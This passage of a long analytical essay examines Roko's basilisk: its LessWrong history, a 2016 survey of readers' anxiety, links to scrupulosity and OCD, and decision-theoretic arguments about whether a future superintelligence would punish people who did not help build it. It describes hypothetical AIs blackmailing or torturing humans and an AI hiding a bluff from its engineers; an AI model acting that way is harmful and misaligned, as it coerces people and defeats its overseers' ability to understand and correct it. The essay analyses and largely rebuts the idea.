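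Both of those accounts come from LessWrong's side, and there were exceptions. Michael Anissimov, MIRI's former advocacy director, wrote in December 2013 that people were foolish not to take the basilisk seriously. RationalWiki's editors reported that some LessWrong users were trying to work out how to erase traces of themselves so that no future AI could reconstruct them. These users took the threat seriously, but hiding from an AI is very different from working to create it. Bensinger seems right that nobody had found a community of believers of the kind the press implied.

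### Self-fulfilling or inevitable?

"Hyperstition" is a term from the philosopher Nick Land's circle for a fiction that becomes real because people act on it. Land was delighted by the basilisk, and his 2014 horror novella *Phyl-Undhu* features a technological cult that resembles LessWrong. The blogger at Rough Beast had already written about bringing the beast into existence by thinking about it, and the writer at Last Word on Nothing joked that telling readers about the superintelligence made it more likely to exist.

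For the basilisk to come true in this way, people would have to hear of it, believe it and help build an AI, and that AI would have to punish those who had not helped. The first steps are possible, because a frightening or exciting prediction about AI can draw people into the field, though the best-known person to take up AI work for fear of the basilisk is a fictional character, Gilfoyle. The last step does not follow, because people who build an AI have some say in what it is for. Yudkowsky wrote that if he expected a particular design to torture people who had not helped, he would build a different one.

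In September 2026 Burneko used the basilisk to attack the AI industry. Two engineers from the AI company Anthropic had written on Twitter that AI might kill everyone, and one put the chance above 10% within a decade. One of them had resigned, but Burneko objected that nearly everyone else who made such predictions kept building the technology. He concluded that they wanted the public to accept AI as inevitable and argue about how to build it instead of whether to. He saw the same trick in the basilisk, which "makes the future into the past" by asking people to obey something they could still decide not to create.

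This argument works well against Gilfoyle's version, which takes the AI's arrival for granted, but badly against Roko's, since he thought people could and should refuse to build the AI. Burneko was also guessing at motives. An engineer might sincerely fear AI and stay in the job because she expects less careful people to build it if she leaves. *Roko's basilisk*, a page on the technology site Metavert, also compares that reasoning to the basilisk, but the pressure in a race to build AI comes from living competitors, who can be observed and bargained with.

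The same page ends with an assurance of great respect for all future superintelligent entities. People have made this joke since the basilisk became famous. In the MetaFilter thread, one member wanted the AI to know that he had been among the first to subscribe. Saying "please" to a chatbot "just in case" is a milder form of the joke, and it is weak evidence of belief. Most people are polite out of habit, and someone who gives a robot uprising as her reason may be joking. Courtesy also takes almost no effort, so even a sincere "just in case" requires only a faint suspicion that it might help. Anyone who accepted Roko's argument would have to expect the AI to want much more than politeness.

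## Why did the idea frighten some readers, and how many?

The basilisk frightened some people, and the earliest known case is older than Roko's post. Roko reported that a person at SIAI, who wished to remain anonymous, had nightmares about the idea. He expected readers to object that nobody would take punishment by a friendly AI seriously enough to act on it, and he needed a counterexample, so he had some reason to exaggerate. But Yudkowsky, who worked at the same organisation, didn't dispute the report, so it is probably true, though it concerns only one person.

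Those nightmares came before both the post and the ban, so neither can have caused them. In the comments under Bensinger's *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko’s basilisk*, one user recalled that "the person who was hideously upset", possibly the same man, had seemed to have extremely strong emotions and to be prone to both anxiety and obsession.

Auerbach's larger claim about breakdowns was still circulating in July 2026, when *I probably should have worked in a Matrix reference* reproduced a passage that relied on it. The closest Yudkowsky's quoted comments come to that claim is a mention of psychological damage in his deletion notice. He wrote the notice within hours of the post going up, too early to know whether anyone's distress would last. He gave no names or numbers, and he was justifying a drastic decision. According to RationalWiki's *Roko's basilisk*, some commenters complained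 that just reading the post had made their punishment more likely, but the article doesn't quote them.

Roko's own regret is better evidence, because he described it himself. In December 2010 he wrote that he wished he had never clicked the link that first led him to transhumanism, the movement to improve human beings through technology. He wrote of ideas with which a person could do himself great harm through a moment's carelessness. He called his estimate of 1 in 500 "not a very small" probability, and it was alarming by the arithmetic in his July comments.

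Some of that alarm may have come from Yudkowsky. Roko said he hadn't thought the material through when he posted it and had since discussed it with Yudkowsky by private email. Another user pointed out that Roko seemed to have changed his mind after their discussion, so his regret was not independent confirmation that the idea was dangerous. By 2020, according to RationalWiki, Roko was publicly comparing the basilisk to Pascal's wager and arguing that both fail for the same reason.

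The emails to RationalWiki suggest that other readers were frightened too. The editor who started the article later explained on LessWrong that the people who sent them knew the basilisk was a silly idea but were obsessing over it anyway. There were too many to answer individually, and the emails stopped once the article existed. Nobody has published them or said how many there were. The editors also wrote a long section of advice for such readers, which they probably wouldn't have done if they had made the readers up, though they may have enjoyed telling a story that embarrassed LessWrong.

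Gwern Branwen, an essayist and long-standing LessWrong user, reported that only a few members seemed to take the basilisk very seriously. He found it funny that outsiders were so sure who was affected when they knew no such people. Another user guessed that fewer than ten people believed in it, and that a somewhat larger group avoided the subject in case Yudkowsky's reaction was justified. Both users formed these impressions while discussion was restricted, when frightened members had good reason to keep quiet. Their impressions also mostly concern belief, but the people who wrote to RationalWiki were afraid of the basilisk even though they didn't believe in it.

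### The 2016 survey

The only real numbers come from a survey of LessWrong's "diaspora", the readers who had by then scattered across many blogs. The survey ran from 24 March to 1 May and had 3,083 respondents, according to the *2016 LessWrong Diaspora Survey Analysis*. The organiser, a user called ingres, gave the basilisk a whole section because one or two questions would have left too much room for speculation.

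About 1,600 people answered the question "Have you ever felt any sort of anxiety about the Basilisk?" Of these, 142 (8.8%) said yes, 189 (11.8%) said "Yes but only because I worry about everything", and 1,275 (79.4%) said no. About one in five had felt some anxiety, though people could truthfully answer yes after only a second of unease.

When the survey asked about current worry, only 29 people said they were worrying about the basilisk. Another 60 said they were, but only because they worried about everything, and 1,522 said no. RationalWiki's editors see a sign of "non-negligible ongoing concern" in the answers to a separate question, which asked whether people had *ever* felt anxious about it, though they acknowledge that the respondents selected themselves. Those answers can't show ongoing concern, because they may include people who have since stopped worrying.

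Respondents also gave the longest time they had ever spent worrying about it:

| Longest time spent worrying | Respondents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 714 | 47.0% |
| A few seconds or a minute | 535 | 35.2% |
| An hour | 176 | 11.6% |
| One to three days | 68 | 4.5% |
| A week | 12 | 0.8% |
| A month or more | 13 | 0.9% |

ingres wrote that 93.8% of those who had worried did so for no more than an hour. That percentage mistakenly includes the people who had never worried at all. Without them it is about 88%, which still means that most of the worry was brief. The other 93 people had worried for a day or more, and four of them chose "years".

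The answers are not entirely consistent, since more than 800 people gave some length of time but only 331 had reported any anxiety. Some of the others may have counted time spent thinking about the argument, or felt that a few uneasy seconds were too little to call anxiety. The bottom row is so small that a dozen joke answers could account for nearly all of it.

ingres suspected joke answers to another question, on which 75 people (5.1%) said that Roko's argument was correct. Eight of them had also said that they didn't know what the basilisk was. ingres regretted not including a control question, such as whether Barack Obama is a hippopotamus, to measure how many people would agree to anything. Only about half of the 75 thought that arguments like Roko's were dangerous for reasons of decision theory, which is strange if they really expected an AI to punish them. A further 339 people accepted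 the argument but thought its conclusions did not apply for other reasons, and 1,055 rejected it.

The survey's percentages cannot be applied to LessWrong's readers as a whole, let alone to everyone who has heard of the basilisk. People chose whether to take part. The most badly frightened may have left the community, as Roko tried to do, while people who found the subject interesting may have been more willing to answer many questions about it. Still, well over a hundred respondents remembered some anxiety, though few respondents remembered much.

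The survey also bears on a remark Auerbach quoted from a friend, that believing in the basilisk might be a "referendum on autism". Respondents with autism were more likely to report anxiety about the basilisk, but the increase was much larger among those with anxiety disorders or obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD). People with schizophrenia seemed less likely to report it, though ingres thought there might be too few of them to tell. These results rely on respondents' own accounts of their mental health.

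People who had worried about the basilisk were twice as likely to have donated to MIRI. According to ingres, anyone capable of worrying about the basilisk probably worried about AI already and donated for that reason. The survey couldn't separate this motive from fear of punishment, but fear seems less likely because the most common donation among those who had worried was $10, far less than Roko's AI demanded.

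### Why some people could not shrug it off

Roko's threat applies to people who already give money and could give more. A conscientious donor who feels guilty about a holiday or a new coat will recognise herself in that description, and she can never be sure she has given enough. A friend who shared lodgings with Roko in Oxford said he often argued against the ideal of radical self-sacrifice for the greatest total good, which he thought isn't found in human beings and isn't a good target to aim for.

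Psychologists call such guilt scrupulosity when it becomes an illness. They usually consider it a form of OCD in which the obsessions concern sin or moral failure. Jonathan Abramowitz and colleagues published a questionnaire in 2002 that measures it with one group of questions about the fear of having sinned and another about the fear of punishment by God. For someone without a religion, an AI that knows what every donor held back could take God's place in these fears. This is an inference, since Abramowitz was not studying people afraid of AI, but the survey's result for OCD is consistent with it.

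Another symptom, "thought-action fusion", is even closer to the basilisk. It includes the belief that thinking about a harm makes it more likely to happen, and was described in 1996 by Roz Shafran, Dana Thordarson and Stanley Rachman. A mother with OCD might think of her child in a car crash and then feel that she has put the child in danger. A therapist can tell her that thinking about a crash doesn't make one more likely. But Roko's readers had an argument that thinking about this particular harm did make it more likely, and Yudkowsky's furious reply seemed to confirm it.

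If understanding the threat is dangerous, so is asking about it. One newcomer who had just read about the basilisk asked under Bensinger's post why an AI that already existed would bother to torture people for not having helped create it, which is one of the best objections to Roko's argument. The newcomer then wondered whether failing to understand might be a protection, and added, "In that case don't tell me!!!" The comment was full of jokes and may not have been entirely serious, but someone who seriously had this worry would be afraid of the explanation most likely to reassure them.

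The obvious alternative, to stop thinking about the idea, is hard to do on purpose. In 1987 the psychologist Daniel Wegner and colleagues asked students to say whatever came into their heads for five minutes while trying not to think of a white bear, and to ring a bell whenever they thought of one. The students kept ringing it. When the experimenters then told them to think of the bear, they thought of it more often than students who had been free to think of it from the start.

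Abramowitz and two colleagues combined the results of many such experiments in 2001 and found a small to moderate rebound. A reader trying not to think about torture would probably experience something similar, but a white bear isn't frightening and the experiments lasted minutes. The rebound can't explain months of distress unless the reader also had something like an anxiety disorder.

The ban kept refutations away from frightened readers, and some people also took it as evidence that the danger was real. In December 2010 one LessWrong user, who had not understood the idea when it first appeared and didn't want to read it again, tried to judge the risk by other people's reactions. Yudkowsky, Roko and a third user had looked at the basilisk and "turned to stone", meaning that they thought the idea dangerous or wished they had never had it, while a fourth had looked and was unharmed. The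 user concluded that the idea was more dangerous than it had first seemed. That inference would be reasonable if these people had formed their views independently, but Roko had been talking to Yudkowsky. The user also left out everyone who had read the post, thought it was silly and said nothing.

RationalWiki's editors noticed that many of the badly affected people thought a simulated copy of them would really be them. A person who believes this cannot count on escaping the AI by dying before it arrives. She may also find the torment easier to picture, because it would happen to her and not to a stranger with her memories. The editors gave no numbers, and nothing in Roko's report suggests that the person with nightmares was thinking about copies.

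Readers could be frightened by the idea without believing the argument. One LessWrong reader compared it with the description of hell in James Joyce's *A Portrait of the Artist as a Young Man*. He had always thought the probability of hell was ludicrously tiny, but after reading Joyce he felt as though it had gone up. Vivid details can make a story feel more likely, even though each added detail makes it less likely to be true.

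### Ziz LaSota

The best-known account of a similar fear comes from the blogger Ziz LaSota, who was involved in the community around LessWrong and MIRI. She wrote that she had come to fear that a coalition of unfriendly AIs would torture her if she kept trying to save the world.

LaSota's fear is often called Roko's basilisk, but it reverses Roko's threat. The AIs she feared were hostile and would punish her for trying to protect humanity, not for doing too little. Giving in to them would therefore mean stopping that work instead of doing more of it. Her fear is closer to the variants that Yudkowsky later said had worried him, in which the AIs have other goals.

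LaSota's account became widely known because of later violence. In 2025 the New York Times and other newspapers reported on the "Zizians", a loose group around her, after investigators linked its members or associates to six deaths in California, Pennsylvania and Vermont. Police in Maryland arrested LaSota that February, and a federal grand jury later indicted her for possessing guns and ammunition while a fugitive, not for any of the killings.

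The evidence doesn't show that the thought experiment drove people to murder. LaSota's account shows that she had been afraid of something like the basilisk, but not that anyone else in the group shared the fear or that it played a part in any of the deaths. She also wrote at length about animal rights, decision theory and her own theories of the mind, so even a direct link between her ideas and the violence would not show that the basilisk was a cause.

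### What has helped

Most people's worry ended within an hour, so they seem to have needed no help. A clear explanation may have been enough for others. The emails to RationalWiki stopped after its article appeared, although frightened readers could soon also find counterarguments elsewhere.

RationalWiki's article first advises readers not to panic, because others have worked through the same fear and calmed down. It then lists the assumptions that must all be true for the threat to work. This helps because a story can feel convincing as a whole even when its parts are doubtful. If ten independent assumptions each had a 50% chance of being true, the chance that all ten were true would be less than one in a thousand. Several of the basilisk's assumptions have a much lower chance than 50%.

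The editors also remind readers that no theory of decision-making is binding on a human being, so someone whose theory requires obeying an imaginary torturer can abandon it. They suggest spending time with people outside LessWrong, preferably not philosophers, and talking about something else. They recommend a therapist for anxiety that persists even though the person knows it is unreasonable. This seems right, because another argument will not do much for someone who already agrees that the idea is silly.

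More arguments may make things worse for a reader with OCD. Reassurance tends to calm an obsessive fear briefly, but then the doubt returns and the person needs to hear it again. Checking a tenth refutation for mistakes may be the same behaviour as going back ten times to check the stove. The standard behavioural treatment is exposure and response prevention, in which the patient faces the frightening thought, usually in gradual steps, and doesn't check or ask for reassurance afterwards. Its use for fear of the basilisk is inferred from its success with other obsessions.

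One LessWrong user jokingly proposed a crude version of exposure therapy, in which the worried reader shouts statements meant to provoke every conceivable supernatural being or future AI, then notices that nothing has happened. That proves little about a punishment supposed to come decades later. In real exposure therapy, the patient practises getting on with her day while leaving the question unanswered, so she doesn't need proof.

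## Would a future AI have any reason to carry out the punishment?

A superintelligence would already exist by the time it could punish anyone for failing to help create it. Suppose someone decided not to donate in 2010 and the AI arrives in 2050. Tormenting her, or a copy of her, would not change her decision, and it would use computing power that the AI could spend on something else. Yudkowsky put this obstacle first when he explained in 2014 why he thought the basilisk fails.

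An AI that followed CDT would see no reason to punish her. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, the MIRI researchers Soares and Fallenstein (2015) describe how such an agent calculates. It starts with a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects. It cuts the arrows that lead into its own act, sets the act to each option in turn and works out what follows. In the AI's diagram, no arrow runs from the punishment in 2050 back to the donation in 2010, so punishing her would not change the donation and would only leave the AI worse off.

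Courts punish past crimes partly to deter future ones, and an AI following CDT could punish for the same reason. But once the AI exists, it is too late for anyone to help or fail to help create it, so punishment can't deter that offence. The AI might still punish people to frighten others who could resist it, though a superintelligence would probably have easier ways of dealing with them.

An AI that starts out with CDT might not keep it. In *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, Caspar Oesterheld notes that a follower of CDT would rewrite itself to behave like a follower of a non-causal theory in some Newcomb-like problems, because others will later predict its behaviour and reward it for being reliable. But rewriting itself can only affect what happens afterwards. An AI that did this in 2050 might start carrying out threats against people who made their predictions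 after 2050, but it would still see no gain in punishing someone for what she did in 2010.

### An AI that chooses policies

The objection is weaker against an AI that follows a logical decision theory, because such an AI may look for the best policy instead of the best act. In the coin toss described earlier, an updateless agent pays after heads because paying is part of the best policy. Slate Star Codex's *The Hour I First Believed* (2018) considers a similar toss. Most people would keep their money after heads, but someone programming an AI would want it to pay, because its willingness to pay determines whether it wins when the coin lands tails.

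Roko's AI would be in the position of the person who has just seen heads. It can see from the donor's bank records that she kept her money. To punish her anyway, it must choose as though it didn't know this, by following the policy that would have been best before there were any records, even though doing so in her case is a pure loss.

Carrying out the punishment when it can no longer affect donations looks like a refusal to learn from evidence. Yudkowsky and Soares consider the same complaint about Fiona, an imaginary follower of functional decision theory who won't pay a blackmailer even after receiving the letter. She reckons that an agent who paid at that point would be a tempting target and would lose more overall, so she has no wish to switch to causal decision theory. Roko's AI would be making the threat instead of receiving it, but it could defend its stubbornness in the same way.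 However, Fiona benefits only because blackmailers can foresee that she will refuse, so the AI would benefit only if donors could foresee that it would punish.

A defender of the basilisk could suppose that the AI commits itself to the punishment as soon as it exists, before it looks at any records. This would make the punishment more certain but no more useful, because the commitment could have influenced the donor only if she had foreseen it decades earlier.

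### When would a policy of punishing pay?

A short calculation shows how much depends on what donors can foresee. It uses five quantities:

- *B* is the value to the AI of one person's help.
- *q* is the chance that she helps if she expects no punishment.
- *p* is the chance that she helps if she expects the AI to punish her for not helping.
- *c* is the cost to the AI of punishing one person.
- *t* is the chance that her expectation tracks the AI's real policy, so that she expects punishment if the AI would punish and expects none if it would not.

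With a chance of 1 − *t*, she would expect the same thing whatever the AI's policy was, and the policy makes no difference to her. Adopting a policy of punishing therefore raises the chance that she helps by *t* × (*p* − *q*). The AI must punish her if she doesn't help, which has a chance of about 1 − *p*. So the policy pays roughly when

*B* × *t* × (*p* − *q*) > *c* × (1 − *p*).

Suppose the AI gains 100 from one person's help and loses 1 by punishing one person. Suppose also that people have a 10% chance of helping without the threat and a 20% chance if they expect punishment. The left side is then 100 × *t* × 0.1, or 10*t*, and the right side is 0.8, so the AI gains from the policy if *t* is greater than 0.08.

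With the same numbers and 1,000 people, punishing raises the number of helpers from 100 to 200 if people's expectations track the AI's policy perfectly. The AI gains 10,000 units of value from the extra help and loses 800 by punishing the 800 people who didn't help. If expectations track the policy less well, the gain shrinks, but the AI still loses value by carrying out the punishments.

| *t* | Value of the extra help | Cost of the punishments | Net result for the AI |
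|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 800 | +9,200 |
| 0.08 | 800 | 800 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 800 | −700 |
| 0 | 0 | 800 | −800 |

When *t* is 0, the policy is a pure loss, however much the AI values help. The same is true when *p* equals *q*, which could happen because people who expect punishment refuse on principle or have nothing more to give.

For simplicity, the calculation treats everyone's help as equally valuable and assumes that the AI never punishes the wrong person. It also assumes that people whose expectations don't track the AI's policy expect punishment anyway. If they expect none, fewer of them help, and *t* must exceed about 0.089 instead of 0.08. The AI carries out punishments only if somebody builds it, so if that is in doubt, the policy's expected downside for the AI is smaller than the calculation suggests. The calculation also ignores the option of offering rewards instead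 and, for now, the possibility that frightened people will fight the AI.

The numbers are made up, but they show that the link between a person's expectation and the AI's behavior need not be strong. Here, *t* is the chance that a person expects punishment from an AI that would punish, minus the chance that she expects it from one that would not. If she judged each kind of AI correctly 54% of the time, *t* would be 0.54 − 0.46 = 0.08.

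Soares and Fallenstein make a similar point about the prisoner's dilemma. In their version, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and the other player gets nothing. They think it is prudent to cooperate with an opponent who will make the same choice 90% of the time. Cooperating then yields 1.8 on average, compared with 1.2 for defecting. So pointing out that nobody can predict a superintelligence perfectly is not enough to answer Roko. His argument requires only that some people's expectations depend at least a little on what the AI would actually do.

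### Can anyone tell what the AI would really do?

Yudkowsky doubted that even this much was possible. In his 2014 explanation, he pointed out that the AI would do best if people believed its threat and it never punished anyone. Suppose all 1,000 people in the example expect punishment, so 200 of them help. If the AI punishes the other 800, it uses resources on 800 punishments. If it lets them off, it has the same 200 helpers and uses none. The AI has a reason to carry out the threat only if people can tell a bluffing AI from a sincere one and would ignore the bluff. Yudkowsky thought that nobody on Earth, including him, knew enough to get into that position, even if they tried.

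A correct guess that the AI will punish does not give it a reason to. Someone who reads about the basilisk on a website and expects torment might turn out to be right, but she would have read the same website and expected the same thing if the future AI were merciful. Her *t* is therefore 0, and whatever the AI gains from her fear, it would gain whether it punished or spared her.

A future AI would have no reason to punish a person unless she could predict what it would do. Popular accounts often focus instead on how well the AI could simulate her, but even perfect prediction would only let it know whether she was going to help.

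In the example of Alice and Bob, Alice can do this because she has Bob's complete program. If Bob were bluffing, she could see that in the code and keep her money. Only a program that would really carry out the threat can influence her, so her *t* is close to 1. If Bob followed CDT, she would see that too, and would know that he wouldn't waste resources punishing her for a choice she had already made.

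Soares and Fallenstein describe another threat that the target can check. A researcher writes a computer virus that will crash the stock market, costing both him and a wealthy AI trader at least $150 million. Once he releases the virus, the trader can prevent the crash only by wiring him $100 million within 24 hours. He sends the trader a message demonstrating that the virus is in place. The trader can tell that he isn't bluffing, because the crash no longer depends on whether he later decides to go through with it.

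Roko's readers had no program or virus to inspect, because nobody had designed the AI he was writing about. Yudkowsky had also left the central step of CEV unexplained. Even a reader who worked out in detail that one possible superintelligence would punish people could not know that anyone would build that one rather than a quite different one.

The engineers who build a superintelligence might do better. Soares and Fallenstein imagine programmers who know an AI's inner workings so well that they can predict with 90% accuracy whether it will cooperate with them. Similar accuracy about punishment would give them a *t* of 0.8, ten times what the example requires. But they would have to understand nearly all of the AI, because an AI that meant to bluff would have a reason to hide this in any part they did not understand. Engineers who could see that their design was going to torment people could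 also change it.

Perhaps a donor wouldn't need to inspect anything. If punishing really is the best policy, she and the AI might each work that out from first principles, like the two calculators on Mars and Venus. Oesterheld discusses a game by the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter that shows how people's decisions could be linked even if they can't read each other's minds. Each of 20 participants can either add $2 to everyone else's winnings or take $5 for herself. Each gets $38 if they all give, but only $5 if they all take the money. A participant can expect to win more by giving if her decision to give is linked to a rise of at least 14 percentage points in each other participant's chance of giving. Oesterheld thinks people who reason alike should give.

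In that game, however, the organiser chooses people who think alike and gives them all the same choice. A donor and a superintelligence are not alike, and they face different choices. To work out the AI's best policy, the donor would have to know how closely people's expectations match it, which depends partly on whether people like her can work it out. Her reasoning would also have to reach a different conclusion if punishing were not the best policy. LessWrong's 2016 survey casts doubt on whether people can reason this reliably. Most people rejected Roko's argument but some accepted it, so people who had presumably thought about similar versions reached opposite conclusions about the same AI.

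Roko could reply that the policy can be worthwhile even when *t* is extremely small, if the stakes are high enough. Suppose one donor's help is worth the 10^39 lives calculated earlier from his figures, and that tormenting one person is as bad as 1,000 deaths. With the same *p* and *q* as before, the policy would be worthwhile even if *t* were only 10^-35. Nobody could be sure that the true figure was lower.

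At such tiny values, there is no good reason to assume that a policy of punishing would make the donor more likely to help. One chance in 10^35 that it would make the donor less likely to help is just as easy to imagine, and would cancel the benefit. A superintelligence could also know far more than a human does about how people form their expectations and what this donor's had rested on. It could then adopt a policy of punishing only people who had really been able to tell what it would do, which would leave it with nobody to punish if nobody had been able to tell. Such a policy would fit Roko's suspicion that those who thought hardest about the AI were in most danger, as well as Yudkowsky's warning against thinking about it in detail.

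### Would a benevolent AI do it?

Roko wrote about an AI that wanted to help humanity, so its reasons for punishing anyone had to be humanitarian. RationalWiki's *Roko's basilisk* explains the reasoning using the world's death rate, which is more than 150,000 people a day. If the AI could prevent all of those deaths, about 104 people would die for each minute it was delayed. A donor whose money brought the AI forward by one minute would then save about 104 lives, which is close to the 100 units of value in the earlier example.

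It is harder to justify a value as low as 1 for the downside of punishing her. An AI that did not care about people would count only the computing power it used, but a benevolent AI would also have to count her suffering. If it judged her torment to be as bad as 100 deaths, the right side of the inequality would be 80 and the left side would be 10.4 × *t*. The policy would not be worthwhile even if she predicted the AI perfectly. With a *t* of 1, it would be worthwhile only if her torment were less bad than 13 deaths.

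Much larger benefits would change the result, as Roko's figures for extinction do. But an AI that cared about total suffering would still have reason to avoid the longer torments in later versions of the basilisk. A sentence of billions of years might frighten a few more people into helping than a sentence of one year, but it would cause billions of times as much suffering. The AI would want the mildest punishment that worked, and would prefer to frighten people without punishing anyone if it could.

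Yudkowsky objected to the premise that a benevolent AI would reason this way. In a comment reproduced in RationalWiki's *Roko's basilisk*, he gave a "probability ~0" to a friendly AI torturing people who had not helped it exist. CEV would have the AI act only where people's improved wishes agree, and the wishes of the people it was supposed to punish would count, as would those of their friends and families. The RationalWiki article also mentions Ursula K. Le Guin's story "The Ones Who Walk Away from Omelas", about a happy city that depends on the torture of one child, and notes that most readers do not see it as their ideal city.

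It is hard to see why knowing more and thinking better would lead people to approve of punishing Roko's donors. People do accept some coercion for the common good. Many countries have jailed men who refused to fight in a war, and plenty of citizens thought this was fair. Someone could therefore argue that improved human wishes would allow a penalty for those who understood a danger to everyone and did too little about it. But governments that conscript people usually announce the duty and the penalty beforehand, and jail is much milder than a living hell. Roko's donors would face punishment under a rule nobody had enacted, even though they gave more than most people.

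Yudkowsky's reply is convincing for an AI that really pursues CEV, but less reassuring for one whose builders tried to make it pursue CEV and failed. If they instead built one that simply added up lives, it might accept Roko's reasoning about the greater good. Roko's warning would then be reasonable as a warning about a design mistake. Even so, the machine would have no reason to punish donors who could not tell what it was going to do.

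An AI with some entirely different goal, such as covering the solar system with smiley faces, would not mind hurting people. The punishment would use only some computing power, which a superintelligence might have in abundance. But the threat might change a frightened donor's behaviour without helping the AI, because a donor in 2010 had no way to help that AI in particular. Donations to AI research in general might equally have helped a rival AI with another goal, and donations to SIAI would have gone to people who were trying to prevent such AIs.

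### Help or opposition?

So far the calculation has included only people who respond to the threat of punishment by helping or doing nothing, but people could also try to stop the AI. Gerard predicted this in July 2010 when he warned of a mob at SIAI's gates, and Roko sided with the mob.

Suppose that expecting punishment raises the chance that someone works against the AI by *s*, and that an opponent does damage worth *H*. The policy then pays roughly when

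*t* × (*B* × (*p* − *q*) − *H* × *s*) > *c* × (1 − *p*).

If an opponent does as much damage as a helper does good, *H* is 100. With the earlier numbers, a five-percentage-point rise in the chance of opposition doubles the required *t* from 0.08 to 0.16. A ten-point rise cancels the benefit, so the policy can't be worthwhile. An opponent might easily do more damage than a helper does good. A typical donor pays for a small part of one project, while someone who persuades a government to ban the project can stop everyone working on it.

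There is little evidence on how people react to the threat, and little of it suggests that the threat would help the AI. Roko wanted nobody to build the AI, and some LessWrong users reportedly tried to hide from it. In the comments under *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk*, one reader suggested threatening to build a hostile AI out of spite unless the first one went far out of its way to please him. The 2016 survey found a link between worry and donations to MIRI, but this is weak evidence that the threat works, since the link probably reflects an existing concern about AI.

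An AI would not need to win over everyone, because if a small group could build it, they might do so despite everyone else's objections. People who thought that somebody was bound to build it might also help, because opposing it would not save them. Roko's argument allows for an AI that is coming anyway, since a donor's money might only make it arrive sooner. But one person's help is then worth less to the AI, because she can change only the date. Her help is worth most when the AI can't exist without people like her, but then they can avoid the punishment by refusing together.

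## Should someone who takes the threat seriously give in?

In 2010, Yudkowsky advised ignoring all acausal blackmail. He called this obvious, but admitted in the same comment that nobody had worked out timeless decision theory well enough to prove it. In 2017, he and Soares argued in detail for refusing blackmail, using the example of an ordinary human blackmailer.

### Mechanical blackmail

In the mechanical blackmail problem, as Yudkowsky and Soares describe it, a blackmailer has information that would incriminate both him and his victim. He has written a program that would publish the information, costing each of them $1,000,000. Once the program is running, he can't stop it, and the victim can stop it only by sending him $1,000 within 24 hours. The blackmailer is afraid of incriminating himself, so he runs the program only if he predicts that the victim will pay. Suppose for now that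 his predictions are always right.

Carl, a follower of CDT, pays. The program is already running when he gets the blackmailer's letter, so he must lose either $1,000 or $1,000,000. The blackmailer can predict that Carl will pay, which is why he picks him.

Fiona, who follows functional decision theory, considers what would happen if her reasoning led her to each choice. If it led her to pay, the blackmailer would predict that, and she would lose $1,000. If it led her to refuse, he would predict that too and leave the program alone. She is therefore disposed to refuse and never gets a letter.

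Carl can see that refusers do better, and he would pay to bind himself to refuse before the blackmailer makes his prediction. But he would turn down the same offer if it came too late, as Soares and Fallenstein show with a problem they call retro blackmail. In this variant of the stock-market virus described earlier, the researcher has a copy of the AI trader's original program. Before the researcher decides whether to release the virus, the AI can rewrite itself so that it will never pay.

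An AI that follows CDT may well decline to rewrite itself so that it would refuse to pay. The researcher will base his prediction on the original program, which the AI can no longer affect. If it expects him to predict payment and release the virus, rewriting itself would only raise its loss from the $100 million he demands to the $150 million in damage from the virus. Soares and Fallenstein calculate that it might even spend $49 million to avoid the change. The researcher can foresee this reasoning from the original program, so he releases the virus. An AI that follows a logical decision theory rewrites itself, because it chooses as if its decision also determined what the researcher will find in the original program.

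Roko's readers are in an easier position than this AI, because any superintelligence will arrive after they have decided whether to give in. If it can find out enough about them to punish them, it can presumably also find out that they had resolved not to give in.

Refusing becomes less attractive if the blackmailer makes mistakes. Yudkowsky and Soares suppose there is a 0.0009 probability that he wrongly expects a refuser to pay. Among 10,000 refusers like Fiona, nine would then get the letter, refuse and lose $1,000,000 each, an average loss of $900 per person across the group. If all 10,000 were payers, they would all get letters and lose $1,000 each. Fiona therefore refuses even after getting the letter, although she knows the blackmailer was wrong about her.

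| Chance that the blackmailer wrongly threatens a refuser | Average loss for payers | Average loss for refusers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | $0 |
| 0.09% | $1,000 | $900 |
| 0.1% | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| 0.11% | $1,000 | $1,100 |
| 1% | $1,000 | $10,000 |

Fiona pays if the rate is above 0.1%, so functional decision theory sometimes recommends paying blackmailers. (Yudkowsky and Soares say she would pay at a rate of 0.011%, which must be a slip, probably for 0.11%.) The damage in this case is 1,000 times the demand, so refusing is the better policy only if refusers are less than a thousandth as likely as payers to be threatened.

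A fixed error rate is a little unfair to refusers, because a blackmailer who knew he made mistakes would be more careful. He gains $1,000 when someone pays and loses $1,000,000 when someone refuses, so he needs to be more than 99.9% sure of payment before he runs the program. If most people refused, he would rarely be that sure that someone would pay.

### After the letter arrives

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz refereed Yudkowsky and Soares' paper on functional decision theory for a journal, and he explains in *On Functional Decision Theory* why he found the theory unconvincing. In his example, a blackmailer threatens to reveal something you have done that would ruin you, and a single payment of $1 would keep it secret. The blackmailer is an extremely good predictor but not a perfect one. You are certain you will never face a similar situation again, so refusing can't discourage future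 blackmailers. Schwarz thinks you should obviously pay. Someone who follows functional decision theory would refuse, because people who refuse are rarely blackmailed. Schwarz objects that you are already being blackmailed, and escaping that "isn't on the table".

The philosopher William MacAskill gives a more extreme example in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019). You have to take one of two open boxes. The left box contains a bomb that will burn you to death if you take that box. The right box is empty, and taking it costs $100. Long ago, a predictor who is wrong once in a trillion trillion cases simulated you to predict your choice. She put a bomb in the left box only if she predicted that you would take the right one, and she left a note saying that she had predicted this. You are the last person in the universe, so nobody will react to your choice.

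According to MacAskill, Fiona takes the left box and burns. A policy of taking the left box saves her $100 in all but one case in a trillion trillion, so she calculates that it is better unless she values her life at more than $10^26. MacAskill thinks any plausible theory should respect a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs, under which someone who knows for certain what each option will bring should take the best one. Fiona violates this principle by taking a box she knows contains a bomb.

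Defenders of refusal answer that these stories begin too late, after the prediction has been made. The AI researcher Abram Demski replied to MacAskill's essay that a decision problem should come with an account of how people end up facing it. Almost everyone who is disposed to take the left box finds no bomb in it. Taking the left box is the best policy if we compare the policies from before the prediction.

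A reader offered another defence in a comment on Schwarz's post. The person holding the letter might be only the version of the victim that the blackmailer imagines when he makes his prediction, in which case her response would decide whether the real victim gets a letter. Schwarz replied that he was sure he was the real version of himself.

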